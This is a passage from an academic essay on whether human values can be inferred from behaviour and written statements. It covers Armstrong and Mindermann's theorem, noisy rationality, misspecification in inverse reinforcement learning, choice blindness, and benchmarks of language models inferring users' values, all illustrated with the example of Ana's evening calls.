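Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the rule-follower is still among the simplest. If we require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we exclude the three degenerate explanations but allow mixtures of them, such as one in which Ana is perfectly rational on weekdays and follows a rule at weekends.

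### Assumptions that break the tie

The observer needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. A modest one can be enough. In the small version of Ana's case, he could assume that when she is rested she does what she values, and that tiredness does not change which option she values more. That leaves only one of the four answers, that she values calls more on every evening.

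He might instead trust her tired evenings, perhaps because she stops trying to impress anyone when she is tired. If he keeps the second assumption, he must then conclude that she values videos more. Ana's policy is the same either way, so he can't use it to decide which evenings to trust. Economists who propose criteria for mistakes are trying to state such assumptions in general terms.

Philosophy can supply some of them. If Watson is right that we can't value something we are never inclined to act on, the perfectly anti-rational Ana is impossible, and so is an Ana who values her father while following a rule that ignores him. The theorem allows these cases because it treats values and planner as completely independent. But Watson's condition doesn't rule out either of the two believable explanations, since in both Ana sometimes acts on what she values.

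Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even stronger than hers. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Looking inside her head might help us tell which goal she has. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know that the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest, and human brains have no such labels.

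In practice we would watch Alice on an occasion when she knew Bob's hand. We would then be assuming that she wants the same things on both occasions and acts sensibly on at least one of them. Such assumptions come so easily that we rarely notice making them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that they must share normative assumptions which they didn't learn from observation. (Statements are actions too, so the theorem also covers what people say. Whether language can supply the missing assumptions is a separate question.)

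### Noisy rationality

The best-known assumption of this kind in inverse reinforcement learning is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality. It allows people to make mistakes, but requires that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The probability that Ana takes action a in situation s is:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum is over all the actions b open to her. Q(s, a) is the total value to her of taking action a, including what it leads to later. β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

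With two options, the formula simplifies to:

ln [P(videos) / P(call)] = β × [Q(videos) − Q(call)]

Ana chose videos four times as often as calls, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. If β is 1, an hour of videos is worth about 1.39 units more to her than a call. An observer who assumes only that β is positive can still conclude that videos are worth more to her. If β were −1, the same ten evenings would imply that calls are worth about 1.39 units more. So noisy rationality rules out the anti-rational explanation by assuming that β is positive.

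Even people who accept the formula can disagree about which of Ana's choices were mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists arrived at the same formula separately. Economists assume that a person always takes the best option but responds to things the observer can't see, so calling her father was the better choice on the two evenings Ana did it. One early method in computer science treats departures from the best option as errors, which would make the same two calls mistakes.

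The assumption works well for some purposes. Google used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to infer what travellers want from a route, and according to Rawat and Rust the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. It is reasonable to think that travellers mostly choose the routes they want, and that their mistakes don't all point the same way.

Ana's mistakes might well all be in the same direction. Suppose we record her evenings for a year and find that she watches videos on 80% of tired evenings and 35% of rested ones. By the formula, with β at 1, videos lead by 1.39 units when she is tired, and calls lead by about 0.62 units when she is rested. Tiredness therefore shifts the difference by about 2 units in favour of videos. If that shift is a bias, we should subtract the 2 units, and calls are worth more to her on every evening. If rest is worth more to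 her when she is tired, we should keep them. We can measure the effect of tiredness from a year of records, but we can't tell from them whether it is a bias.

An observer who assumes that people are noisily rational will mistake some biases for values. Under this model, a person with two options never chooses the worse one more than half the time, so a bias that makes someone choose the worse option most of the time looks like a value. More data would only make the observer more confident in this mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, which found that in practice the method infers the wrong preferences when people repeat the same suboptimal action.

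### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

No one expects to model a human planner perfectly, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They call the observer's model *misspecified* if it differs from the process that really produces the behaviour. A model is robust to a given error if the reward function the observer infers is always within a chosen distance of the true one. Two reward functions count as close if it would be safe to pursue one in place of the other. Their analysis suggests that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

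*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines robustness as a guarantee that must hold for every reward function under consideration, so a model of behaviour may fail the test because of a few bad cases. The paper also reports experiments by Chan and colleagues that used several models from behavioural psychology. In those experiments, wrong models sometimes led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An observer who doesn't know whether he is facing one of the bad cases should worry about the large errors, but he also has a reason to keep improving his model.

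According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model that assumes people choose perfectly is not robust to any misspecification, while one that assumes noisy rationality is robust to many kinds. But none of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how actions lead to consequences, or about the *discount rate*, which measures how much less people care about later rewards than immediate ones.

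The discount rate matters because it changes what an observer infers from the same choice. Suppose a call takes Ana one unit of effort tonight and gives her some pleasure at the weekend, and she is exactly torn about whether to make it. If the observer thinks weekend pleasure counts for 0.9 as much to her as the same pleasure tonight, he will infer that the pleasure is worth about 1.1 units. If it actually counts for 0.5 as much, the pleasure is worth 2 units, and he has underestimated it by nearly half.

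Most models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. A large body of research suggests that they put extra weight on what is immediate, which could explain why Ana plans on Sunday to call on Monday and then doesn't. An observer who assumed a constant rate might wrongly conclude that her values had changed overnight. We can add this and many other biases to the model, but Skalse and Abate don't think we will ever realistically have a model with no misspecification. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology.

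### What more data can settle

Even if we knew that Ana was perfectly rational, her behaviour would not fully determine her reward function. Rawat and Rust give the general form of the problem. Take any reward function r, and any function h that assigns a number to each situation. If γ is the weight she gives to tomorrow, and s′ is the situation she will be in then, the following reward function leads to exactly the same choices:

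r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

For example, perhaps Ana cares about being in touch with her father, and calls only because that keeps them in touch. Or perhaps she enjoys the calls and doesn't care about being in touch. If every call leaves them in touch the next day, and nothing else does, we can choose the numbers so that both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. (We can do this by setting h to the value of being in touch when they are in touch, and to 0 when they are not.) But the explanations predict different behaviour if her father starts sending her a message every morning. If she cares only about being in touch, she will then have no reason to call.

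So two reward functions that fit equally well can give different predictions in a new environment. Rawat and Rust also report more encouraging work by van der Laan and colleagues and by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, which shows that observers can sometimes predict what would happen under new conditions without knowing which reward function is true. For example, if somebody offers Ana a bonus for calling, we know how much the bonus is worth to her, and nothing else changes, the formula implies that both explanations predict the same response. This is because adding the same amount to both reward functions doesn't change how they are related.

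That helps anyone who wants to forecast what Ana will do. It helps less with what she values, because Rawat and Rust's survey deals with models in which people choose rationally. Observing such people in new environments can also help. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. Without the assumption of rationality, new environments don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation.

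Observers can separate values from mistakes more easily when they already know one of the two. In a study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues inferred what players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They could do this because they could safely assume that a professional wants to win the game. No assumption about how Ana wants to spend her evenings is as safe.

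Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records, but a person prefers different actions in them. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove that any procedure that uses only the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however many records of this kind it has. The procedure will give each answer as often in one world as in the other, so if it is right 70% of the time in one, it can be right at most 30% of the time in the other.

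Suppose a diarist is considering baptism and describes friendly dinners with missionaries. Two people could write this same diary but differ in a preference about commitment that neither has yet expressed. Another description of dinner would not distinguish them, but a reliable statement of the preference could, as could an intervention or a good reason to rule out one of the two possibilities.

The proposition assumes that the records are identical in both worlds, but does not show that this is true of any real person's records. If the diarist who wanted to join wrote even slightly more warmly about the missionaries, a reader who knew what warmth indicated could tell the two cases apart, given a long enough diary. Alpay and Alpay describe their result as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

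### Is this only the problem of induction?

One reply is that all induction rests on assumptions that the data do not supply. No set of observations proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet we don't conclude that astronomy is impossible. On this view, we shouldn't expect more from the study of values.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers by imagining a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but this doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer would build the same satellite with either. Hypotheses about preferences can also agree on every prediction, but someone who acts on the wrong one may do great harm. A helper who thinks Ana is weak when tired will dial her father's number for her, while a helper who accepts the opposite hypothesis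 will tell her father to stop expecting calls. Both helpers make the same predictions about what Ana will do in the evenings, so no failed prediction will ever show either of them that he is wrong.

A reader's comment on the essay gives a more realistic example. Someone who drinks a lot of coffee may want it, or may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. Helping her cut down seems kind. But the same kind of reasoning could count a person's abstinence from heroin as a mistake, because someone who has never taken it would probably behave as if she wanted it once she had tried it.

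Armstrong is right that errors about values are harder to detect than most errors in science, and that they can matter more. But this doesn't make our assumptions about values unjustified. Another comment on the essay points out that even in the physical case, someone who cared about angels might act differently depending on which theory she believed. So the same trouble can arise wherever people care about a difference that no observation would reveal. Whether other people feel pain is arguably another example. Most of us are sure that they do, and act on it, without having ruled out every alternative by observation.

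The comparison with induction therefore counts against the view that behaviour can tell us nothing about values because we need assumptions to interpret it, but it doesn't support the hope that enough data will make those assumptions unnecessary.

### Adding reflection to the model

Suppose Ana used to watch videos whenever she was tired, but on Sunday she thought about her evenings, and now she calls her father even when she is tired. This may seem to give the observer the evidence he was missing, because he can now see which way of spending the evening she endorses after reflection.

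But a policy covers every situation, including those that come after reflection, so the theorem still applies. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar problem in an appendix on manipulation. They consider a machine that changes what a person does, and ask whether it has changed her reward function or overridden it. If we ask the same question about Sunday, at least three explanations fit the evenings before and after:

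- Ana acted on her values all along, and her values changed on Sunday.
- She valued the calls all along, and on Sunday she corrected a mistake.
- She valued her rest all along, and on Sunday her sister shamed her into acting against her values.

How a good friend should respond depends on which of these happened. If Ana corrected a mistake, the friend might remind her of her conclusion the next time she reaches for the video app. If her sister shamed her, the friend should tell her she is allowed to rest.

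To distinguish such cases, Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as overriding a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function. But to apply this definition to Sunday, we would already have to know what Ana valued. The definition also has no neutral starting point, so a helper who could have made Ana more rational but left her as she was would count as overriding her too.

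A company can make this mistake in a self-serving way. It shows people manipulative advertisements, sees that they buy the product, and concludes that they must really like it. The advertisements changed its customers' behaviour, but the company treats that change as evidence of what they already liked.

The case for trusting later behaviour is strongest when someone is still finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They ask what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning, and the answer depends on how she learns.

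An observer who assumes only that a viewer's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time can work out her favourite genre but not much else. If she always picks thrillers, she may dislike everything else, or she may like all genres equally. If her choices instead become noisily rational, she will still pick other genres now and then, and how often she picks them shows how much she likes them. The observer can then recover her whole reward function, with an error that shrinks as she learns, by counting how often she chooses each genre and working backwards through the formula for noisy rationality. To do this, he must know β, which sets how noisy her choices are, and how the values are scaled.

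These results assume that the viewer has a fixed reward function and that her estimates of it become more accurate, so her later choices are better informed about her values than her earlier ones. This is reasonable for films. But suppose Ana watches slightly more videos every month. An observer using the same method would conclude that she is learning how much she likes them, while a friend might say that she is forming a habit. The observer has to decide whether her later choices are better informed before he can infer her values from them.

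The three views of reflection require different assumptions here. On the discovery view, reflection is another way to detect values that already exist, and the observer has to assume that it is more accurate than what Ana did on her tired evenings. On the making view, her conclusion on Sunday may have given her a value that she did not have on Saturday. The observer then has to make an assumption about whether she reached that conclusion herself or gave in to her sister.

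The idealizing view changes the problem more. Suppose a fully specified procedure has Ana sleep well, hear how her father spends his evenings, talk to a friend who takes neither side, and then sincerely say which use of the hour she stands by. If her verdict determines what she values, there is no separate reward function behind it for a biased planner to distort. What she would say is part of her policy, so an observer who knew the whole policy would know what she values. In this respect, values are easier to infer from behaviour, at least in principle, if reflection determines them.

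But choosing a procedure still requires the normative assumption. Ana might give a different verdict if her sister always spoke last, and her policy covers that conversation as well. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some participants changed their minds. To count such a change as a correction, the observer has to assume that the argument improved the participants' judgement and didn't just wear them down.

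## What statements and written texts add

After the eighth evening of videos, Ana sends her sister a message: "I wish I had called. I told Dad I was busy, and I wasn't. I don't want to treat him like that." Nobody asked her to think about her evenings, so the message is observational data, like her phone log. But it also contains a judgement about what she did and a standard she thinks she failed to meet. The message therefore includes some of her reflection, whereas premise 2 of the sceptical argument was that records of what people do and say leave their reflection out.

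People often put their reflection into words, and an observer can learn different things from different kinds of statement. If Ana apologises to her father, she accepts blame, which is hard to do. When she advises a friend whose mother is lonely, she has no video waiting, so temptation has less influence on what she says, though she may only be repeating the usual advice. When she criticises a cousin for neglecting his parents, an observer can check whether she applies the same standard to herself. A change of mind is especially useful if she explains it. An observer can see from her call log that she has started calling more often, but he learns why when she writes that she hadn't known her father waits by the phone.

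A defender of premise 2 could reply that all this is actual, imperfect reflection, and that Ana's values depend on what she would conclude under ideal conditions. No record can contain thinking that never happened, but on the idealizing view we can still use ordinary facts about Ana to predict her conclusion, so the sceptical argument fails at premise 3. On the making view, her values depend partly on thinking she actually does, and people often write such thinking down. So premise 2 is least plausible on the making view, even though that view otherwise gives the sceptical argument its best support.

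### What one remark is worth

Before he saw the message, an observer who allowed for a possible habit gave a probability of 0.77 that Ana would endorse her video evenings on reflection. How much he should now change that probability depends on how likely she was to say "I wish I had called" if she would endorse them, and how likely if she would not. The probabilities in the middle columns are invented, and the calculation assumes that her log doesn't help predict the remark once we know whether she would endorse her evenings.

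| Where she says it | Chance of the remark if she would endorse her evenings | Chance if she would not | New probability that she would endorse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a message to her sister | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| In a private diary | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| To her father, who is hurt | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

A woman's statement about what she values is strong evidence if she writes it in her diary but weak evidence if she says it to her father, because almost anyone would say it to him, whatever they valued.

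The observer should also find out what Ana says after the two evenings when she does call. Joe, in the dispute about cream cake, might have regretted whichever he ate, the cake or the fruit. If Ana also writes "I wish I'd had the evening to myself" after talking to her father, her regret about the videos is much weaker evidence of which use of the hour she would stand by.

### How well stated values predict conduct

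*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviews studies in which the correlations between moral values and conduct were at most 0.2 to 0.3. General moral values therefore explained at best 4–9% of the variation in what people did. Suppose half of a group say that family comes first, and half of the group call their parents every week. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of those who say it would make the calls, compared with 35% of the others.

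Even these correlations may be too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no link. Many studies of general values also rely on people's broad descriptions of their own behaviour, so they may only be comparing two parts of a person's picture of herself. In three studies of their own, van den Berg and his co-authors compared questionnaire answers about general moral values with reports of everyday acts, such as volunteering and following Covid-19 rules. The values again predicted the acts poorly.

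But values and behaviour are connected. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) analysed data on 176,216 people in 78 countries. People whose values and traits were directed towards others generally did more to help, and were less inclined to things like theft and violence. This pattern was highly consistent across countries and ways of measuring it.

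The correlations are low partly because several things must happen before a general value affects what someone does. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that the person must notice that the value is at stake, judge what it requires, form an intention and carry it out. They describe a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty. He may well refuse to issue a permit to a friend without the proper procedure, but if his friend and a stranger were both drowning, he wouldn't toss a coin to decide whom to save. His questionnaire answers could be sincere and still not predict whom he would save.

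More specific statements predict behaviour better. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about contraception and followed them for two years. The women's general attitude to birth control had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether they used the pill during that time, compared with 0.57 for their attitude to using the pill in the next two years. So "family comes first" is probably a poor guide to how Ana spends her evenings. "I would give up an hour's rest so that Dad isn't alone on a weekday" would be a better one, and it also includes what she would give up.

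These correlations measure how well statements predict conduct, not how well they show what people value. If Ana says that family comes first and then watches videos, she may have been insincere, or she may have failed to act on something she really values. A low correlation is compatible with either. It also means that an observer who has read her log could still learn something from her statement, which he couldn't if statements matched conduct perfectly.

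Values may sometimes affect choices by changing which actions people find attractive. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* describes a study in which people chose between two actions in imagined situations. Their values were related to their choices, but the relation disappeared when the researchers accounted for how attractive each action seemed to them. Perhaps, when Ana is thinking about her father, calling him looks like a nicer way to spend the hour. If so, an observer who asked only whether she had consulted her values would miss their influence.

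### Defending an answer one did not give

People sometimes give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most 26% of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice anyway, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

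Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and it also happens with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate how far they agreed with twelve statements on a clipboard. When a participant turned the page, hidden glue pulled off slips of paper and uncovered reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor people's email now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

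A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reasons a person gives led to her answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats written arguments as a record of how the writer reached her view, but less serious for someone who wants to know what the writer could justify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention psychological theories on which reasons typically do not cause our actions, and reply that reasons can still justify those actions. If Ana thinks of a good reason for calling her father only after she has called him, she may still stand by it. But if she could defend the videos just as easily, we learn little from her defence of the call.

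The experiments don't show that people have no settled moral views. Many participants noticed a change, and those who didn't saw what looked like their own mark on the page, which is normally good evidence of what a person said. Probably few people could be led in this way to argue for neglecting their parents.

In later experiments, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) altered people's answers to political questions and asked for their views again a week later. Participants' attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further among those who had been asked to give arguments for them. This is awkward for the making view, because these people considered a question, gave their own reasons and came away with a lasting opinion. Yet it would be odd to say that they had made a new value for themselves, since the process began with a trick. Someone who holds the making view needs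 to exclude reflection of this kind. An observer can't recognise it from the final, well-argued statement alone, and so also needs to know how the writer came to hold the view.

### How people sort values from mistakes

In everyday conversation, people constantly distinguish what someone values from their mistakes. They say that a friend gave in, is fooling himself, agreed only because his boss was listening, or would have come if he had known. These remarks supply the normative assumptions that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot provide.

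The theorem also covers speech, so if an observer assumes nothing about what Ana's words mean, her saying "I gave in again" is just more behaviour. But when he asks people about trains or the weather, he already assumes that they generally use words with their usual meanings. To use their remarks about weakness and self-deception, he must also assume that speakers are often right about such things. He has some reason to assume this if people who know Ana agree about which of her evenings were lapses.

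People agree a good deal about what acting on a value looks like. While preparing a test for AI systems, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025, *Deep Value Benchmark*) told participants which of two values a person put first and asked which of two products that person would choose. In 200 trials, participants picked the product designed to fit the value 91% of the time. Other participants rated whether various preferences were deep values or shallow preferences. When neutral ratings are excluded, their ratings matched the researchers' classification about 70% of the time.

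But people can agree with one another for the wrong reasons. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014), in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self" in behaviour that they think is morally good. Their views of another person's true self also depended on their own moral values. So when Ana's relatives all say that the calls show the real Ana, they may mainly be expressing approval of calling one's father. Their judgement would be better evidence if they also recognised values in her that they disliked. We should also give more weight to a judgement about her that is shared by people who disagree about how much adult children owe their parents.

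### Could a lie detector help?

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong proposes another way to use language. People's grimaces and hesitation sometimes show that they don't have the values they claim. Armstrong asks why making a false claim about one's values would feel like lying if nobody could ever check it. His answer is that each of us has a mental model of our own values, and that evolution reused this model for interpreting other people. Because these models are broadly similar, people tend to agree about one another's values. For the same reason, our own values feel like facts to us, so lying about them produces the same reactions as lying about facts.

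He therefore suggests training an AI system to detect lies about facts, where we can check the answers, and then using it on what people say about their values. The normative assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

We can test part of this assumption. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) trained a *language model*, a program that has learned the patterns of language from a large body of text, on true and false statements. These were of three kinds: 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of personal memories, and 1,640 descriptions of plans. They also trained versions on two kinds of statement and tested them on the third. This is close to what Armstrong proposes, since it shows whether a program that has learned to detect one sort of lie can recognise another. They report state-of-the-art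 accuracy only for the versions whose training included the kind of statement they were tested on.

One of Loconte and colleagues' findings suggests why the method might fail. Truthful descriptions of plans tended to use more concrete language than false ones, but truthful opinions tended to use less concrete language than false ones. Both differences were among the clearest they found. A program trained on plans to treat concrete language as a sign of truth would therefore tend to misjudge opinions, which are the closest of the three to statements about values.

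Lie detection can be unreliable on new people even when the topic stays the same. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, correctly classified more than 80% of people who wrote true or false statements about their weekend plans. When they tried the method on a new group, accuracy fell to 63%. Neither study tested the facial expressions that Armstrong mentions, and a more capable system might do better. But so far there is little evidence that a detector trained on statements about facts would work on statements about values.

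Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether Ana believes what she says about her values. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, a reader points out that people who claim values they lack are often not lying. They sincerely think of themselves as kind, or as lovers of animals, and overlook what they do. Armstrong could reply that our models of ourselves define our values, so a sincere claim can't be far wrong. But that theory is controversial, and on both the discovery view and the idealizing view, a person can be sincerely mistaken about what she values. A good lie detector would still help a pollster by removing answers that people gave only to please him.

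### What a ranking leaves out

Text can also show why someone prefers one thing to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a *thin* concept, because saying that Ana prefers one option tells us only that she ranks it higher, not what she thinks is better about it. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are *thick*, because they describe something as well as evaluate it. To judge whether calling her father at ten would be considerate, Ana has to know whether he is asleep and whether he wants to talk.

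Suppose two women have identical phone logs. One calls her father because he is lonely, and the other because she thinks a daughter should. If both fathers move into flats near their old friends, the first woman may call less, while the second carries on as before. An observer who knew only how the women had ranked their past evenings could not tell which of them would call less, but he probably could if each had written a few sentences about why she called.

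Preferences do already include this difference. The first woman prefers calling when her father is lonely but not when he has company, so a complete ranking of every possible situation would distinguish her from the second. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such a ranking would be enormously long and would give little guidance in a situation nobody had thought to include. A reason is a much shorter way of describing how someone's preferences extend to new cases, and it also shows how that person would defend them.

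Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. Ana first *evaluates* her options by each value separately, so calling does well on loyalty and watching videos does well on rest. Then she *commensurates* the values, which means comparing them with one another where she can. Finally she *decides*. Some comparisons may have no answer, whereas a standard utility function would give each option one score, as if loyalty and rest could always be traded at some rate. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

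This model makes it easier to say what kind of mistake Ana might have made. She could have failed to notice that her father was lonely, given rest more weight than she would on reflection, or decided to call him but not done it. But the model makes the observer's job harder, because more explanations fit the same evenings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal enough about evaluative concepts, and suggest that AI systems could learn more about them from text.

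In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add that records of preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. But they don't think ordinary text is enough either, since a slogan such as "family comes first" can be read in too many ways. They want *thick models of value*, which would record values in a fixed structure, including how one value supports another, such as when someone cares about her health so that she can be there for her children.

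Edelman and colleagues object that economists who try to clean up preferences have to borrow a standard of full information or undistorted choice from elsewhere. This criticism is fair, but their own approach also needs an outside standard, because they want to separate addictions and fads from what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. They state this normative assumption openly, which makes it easier to challenge. They also acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

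Research on *AI alignment*, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, still relies mainly on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The second figure may be inflated because they began with four well-known papers, including several about training AI systems on human comparisons, and then collected papers that cited them. They also classed 66% of the papers as having a thin conception of values, but their raters agreed on that question only 53% of the time, so the figure is not very reliable. Thick models may be hard to build if researchers who study values cannot agree on which descriptions are thick.

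### What language models learn about people

Language models learn from a great deal of writing in which people explain, defend and criticise what they do. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the models appear to learn how evaluative words relate to other words and can often use them appropriately. They can also predict what particular people will say. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. On one large social survey, the model predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

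This is impressive, but it doesn't show what people would endorse. If Ana tells every pollster that family comes first because that is what people in her family say, a model can predict her answer perfectly, but the prediction doesn't show whether she would stand by it. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who has always refused to extend deadlines. When a student asks for more time after a family emergency, the teacher's AI assistant, which has only her past decisions to go on and not her reasons for them, follows precedent and refuses. The teacher would have agreed, because in a case this serious she cares more about the student than about the rule.

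Ashkinaze and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether language models can go beyond such precedents. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and by coincidence all of them specialise in family medicine. If she must then choose between a family doctor who explains things poorly and a doctor from another specialty who explains them well, an assistant has to guess which feature mattered to her.

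In the benchmark, a language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always choose a product that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicts which the user will choose when the product that avoids harm uses informal language and the one that promotes justice uses formal language. The score is the proportion of predictions that follow the value rather than the surface feature.

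Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The score rose to 0.33 when the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, but fell to 0.25 when they asked the models to reason step by step, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the surface features.

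The user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, so they don't show which prediction is correct, and the 70% figure doesn't mean that the models misread the evidence that often. The benchmark measures which explanation a model assumes when the data fit both. That is worth knowing, because a helpful assistant will often have to make such assumptions, but it isn't obvious that the deeper explanation is always the better guess. Someone who has chosen formal language forty times may just like it. Ashkinaze and his co-authors acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable.

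We also can't compare the score of 0.30 with the 91% that people achieved, because those participants were told which value the user put first. The models were also highly accurate when the researchers told them which values the options expressed. So the models seem to understand what the values mean but have difficulty inferring them from choices. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and later ones may behave differently. But no model, however capable, could determine from these choices alone what the user cared about, while the user could make it clear with one sincere sentence, such as "I want a doctor who explains things to me."

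### Who writes, and for whom

Many people leave few such sentences behind. In 2019, the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter had written 80% of the tweets by American adults. Anyone who used those tweets to study what Americans value would mostly be studying that 10%. Ana's father, who doesn't write online, would appear in the data only when Ana mentioned him.

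People also avoid saying what they think others will disapprove of. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in their study in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Public conversation had misled the men about each other's views, and it would have misled an observer too. After the researchers told them how much support there was, the men became more willing to help their wives look for work.

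Hypocrisy is harder to detect, because a hypocrite says what a sincere person would say. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1997) asked people to divide two tasks, one better than the other, between themselves and someone else, and suggested that tossing a coin would be fair. Among those who tossed the coin, far more than half got the better task. They evidently wanted to look fair, perhaps even to themselves. If someone wrote to ask them how to divide a pleasant job and a dull one, they would probably recommend tossing a coin. Their advice would show that they know people admire fairness, but we would have to watch the toss to learn how much they were prepared to give up to be fair.

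Writers who want to persuade choose reasons they think will move their readers, and these may not be their own reasons. If Ana writes to her employer to ask for shorter hours, she will probably mention her father and leave out the videos, whatever she plans to do with the time. Her letter is good evidence of what she thinks her employer respects. An observer could learn more about her own views from her message to her sister, or from an early draft of the letter that she decided not to send.

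## What people change when they think again

An observer who has read Ana's log and messages still has to guess what she would conclude if she thought again about her evenings. For some kinds of choice, researchers have tested this by recording what people choose, showing them something about their choices that they may have missed, and letting them choose again. A choice that someone makes or keeps after this is a *considered choice*. People still aren't perfectly informed when they make considered choices. But if first choices were a poor guide even to these, it would be hard to trust first choices as evidence of what people would want after much better reflection.

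### Choosing a retirement income twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between imaginary investments that would fix their yearly income in retirement. One choice was between a certain $150,000 a year and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. The same choices came up in several formats. Sometimes the screen showed a series of decisions the student would face between the ages of 35 and 50, and sometimes it showed only the final incomes and their probabilities. According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the format shouldn't affect what anyone chooses.

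Later in the session, a computer showed each student the pairs of choices in which she had answered differently in two formats. It asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. She could keep both answers, change either one, or swap them. The computer also showed her some pairs in which her answers already agreed, to check whether people change their minds merely because somebody asks. Of the 596 students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. These students revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs they saw and 1.9% of the consistent ones.

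So the returning students kept most of their first choices. At the start, they were inconsistent in 22.4% of the pairs where they could have been. If the two revision rates applied to every pair, one pass would change about 12% of the pairs, usually by changing only one of the two answers. This estimate is rough because the 46.0% is an average over several rounds. By the end of the second session, inconsistency had fallen to 8.4%. Circular choices, like those of Carlsmith's traveller, had fallen from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%.

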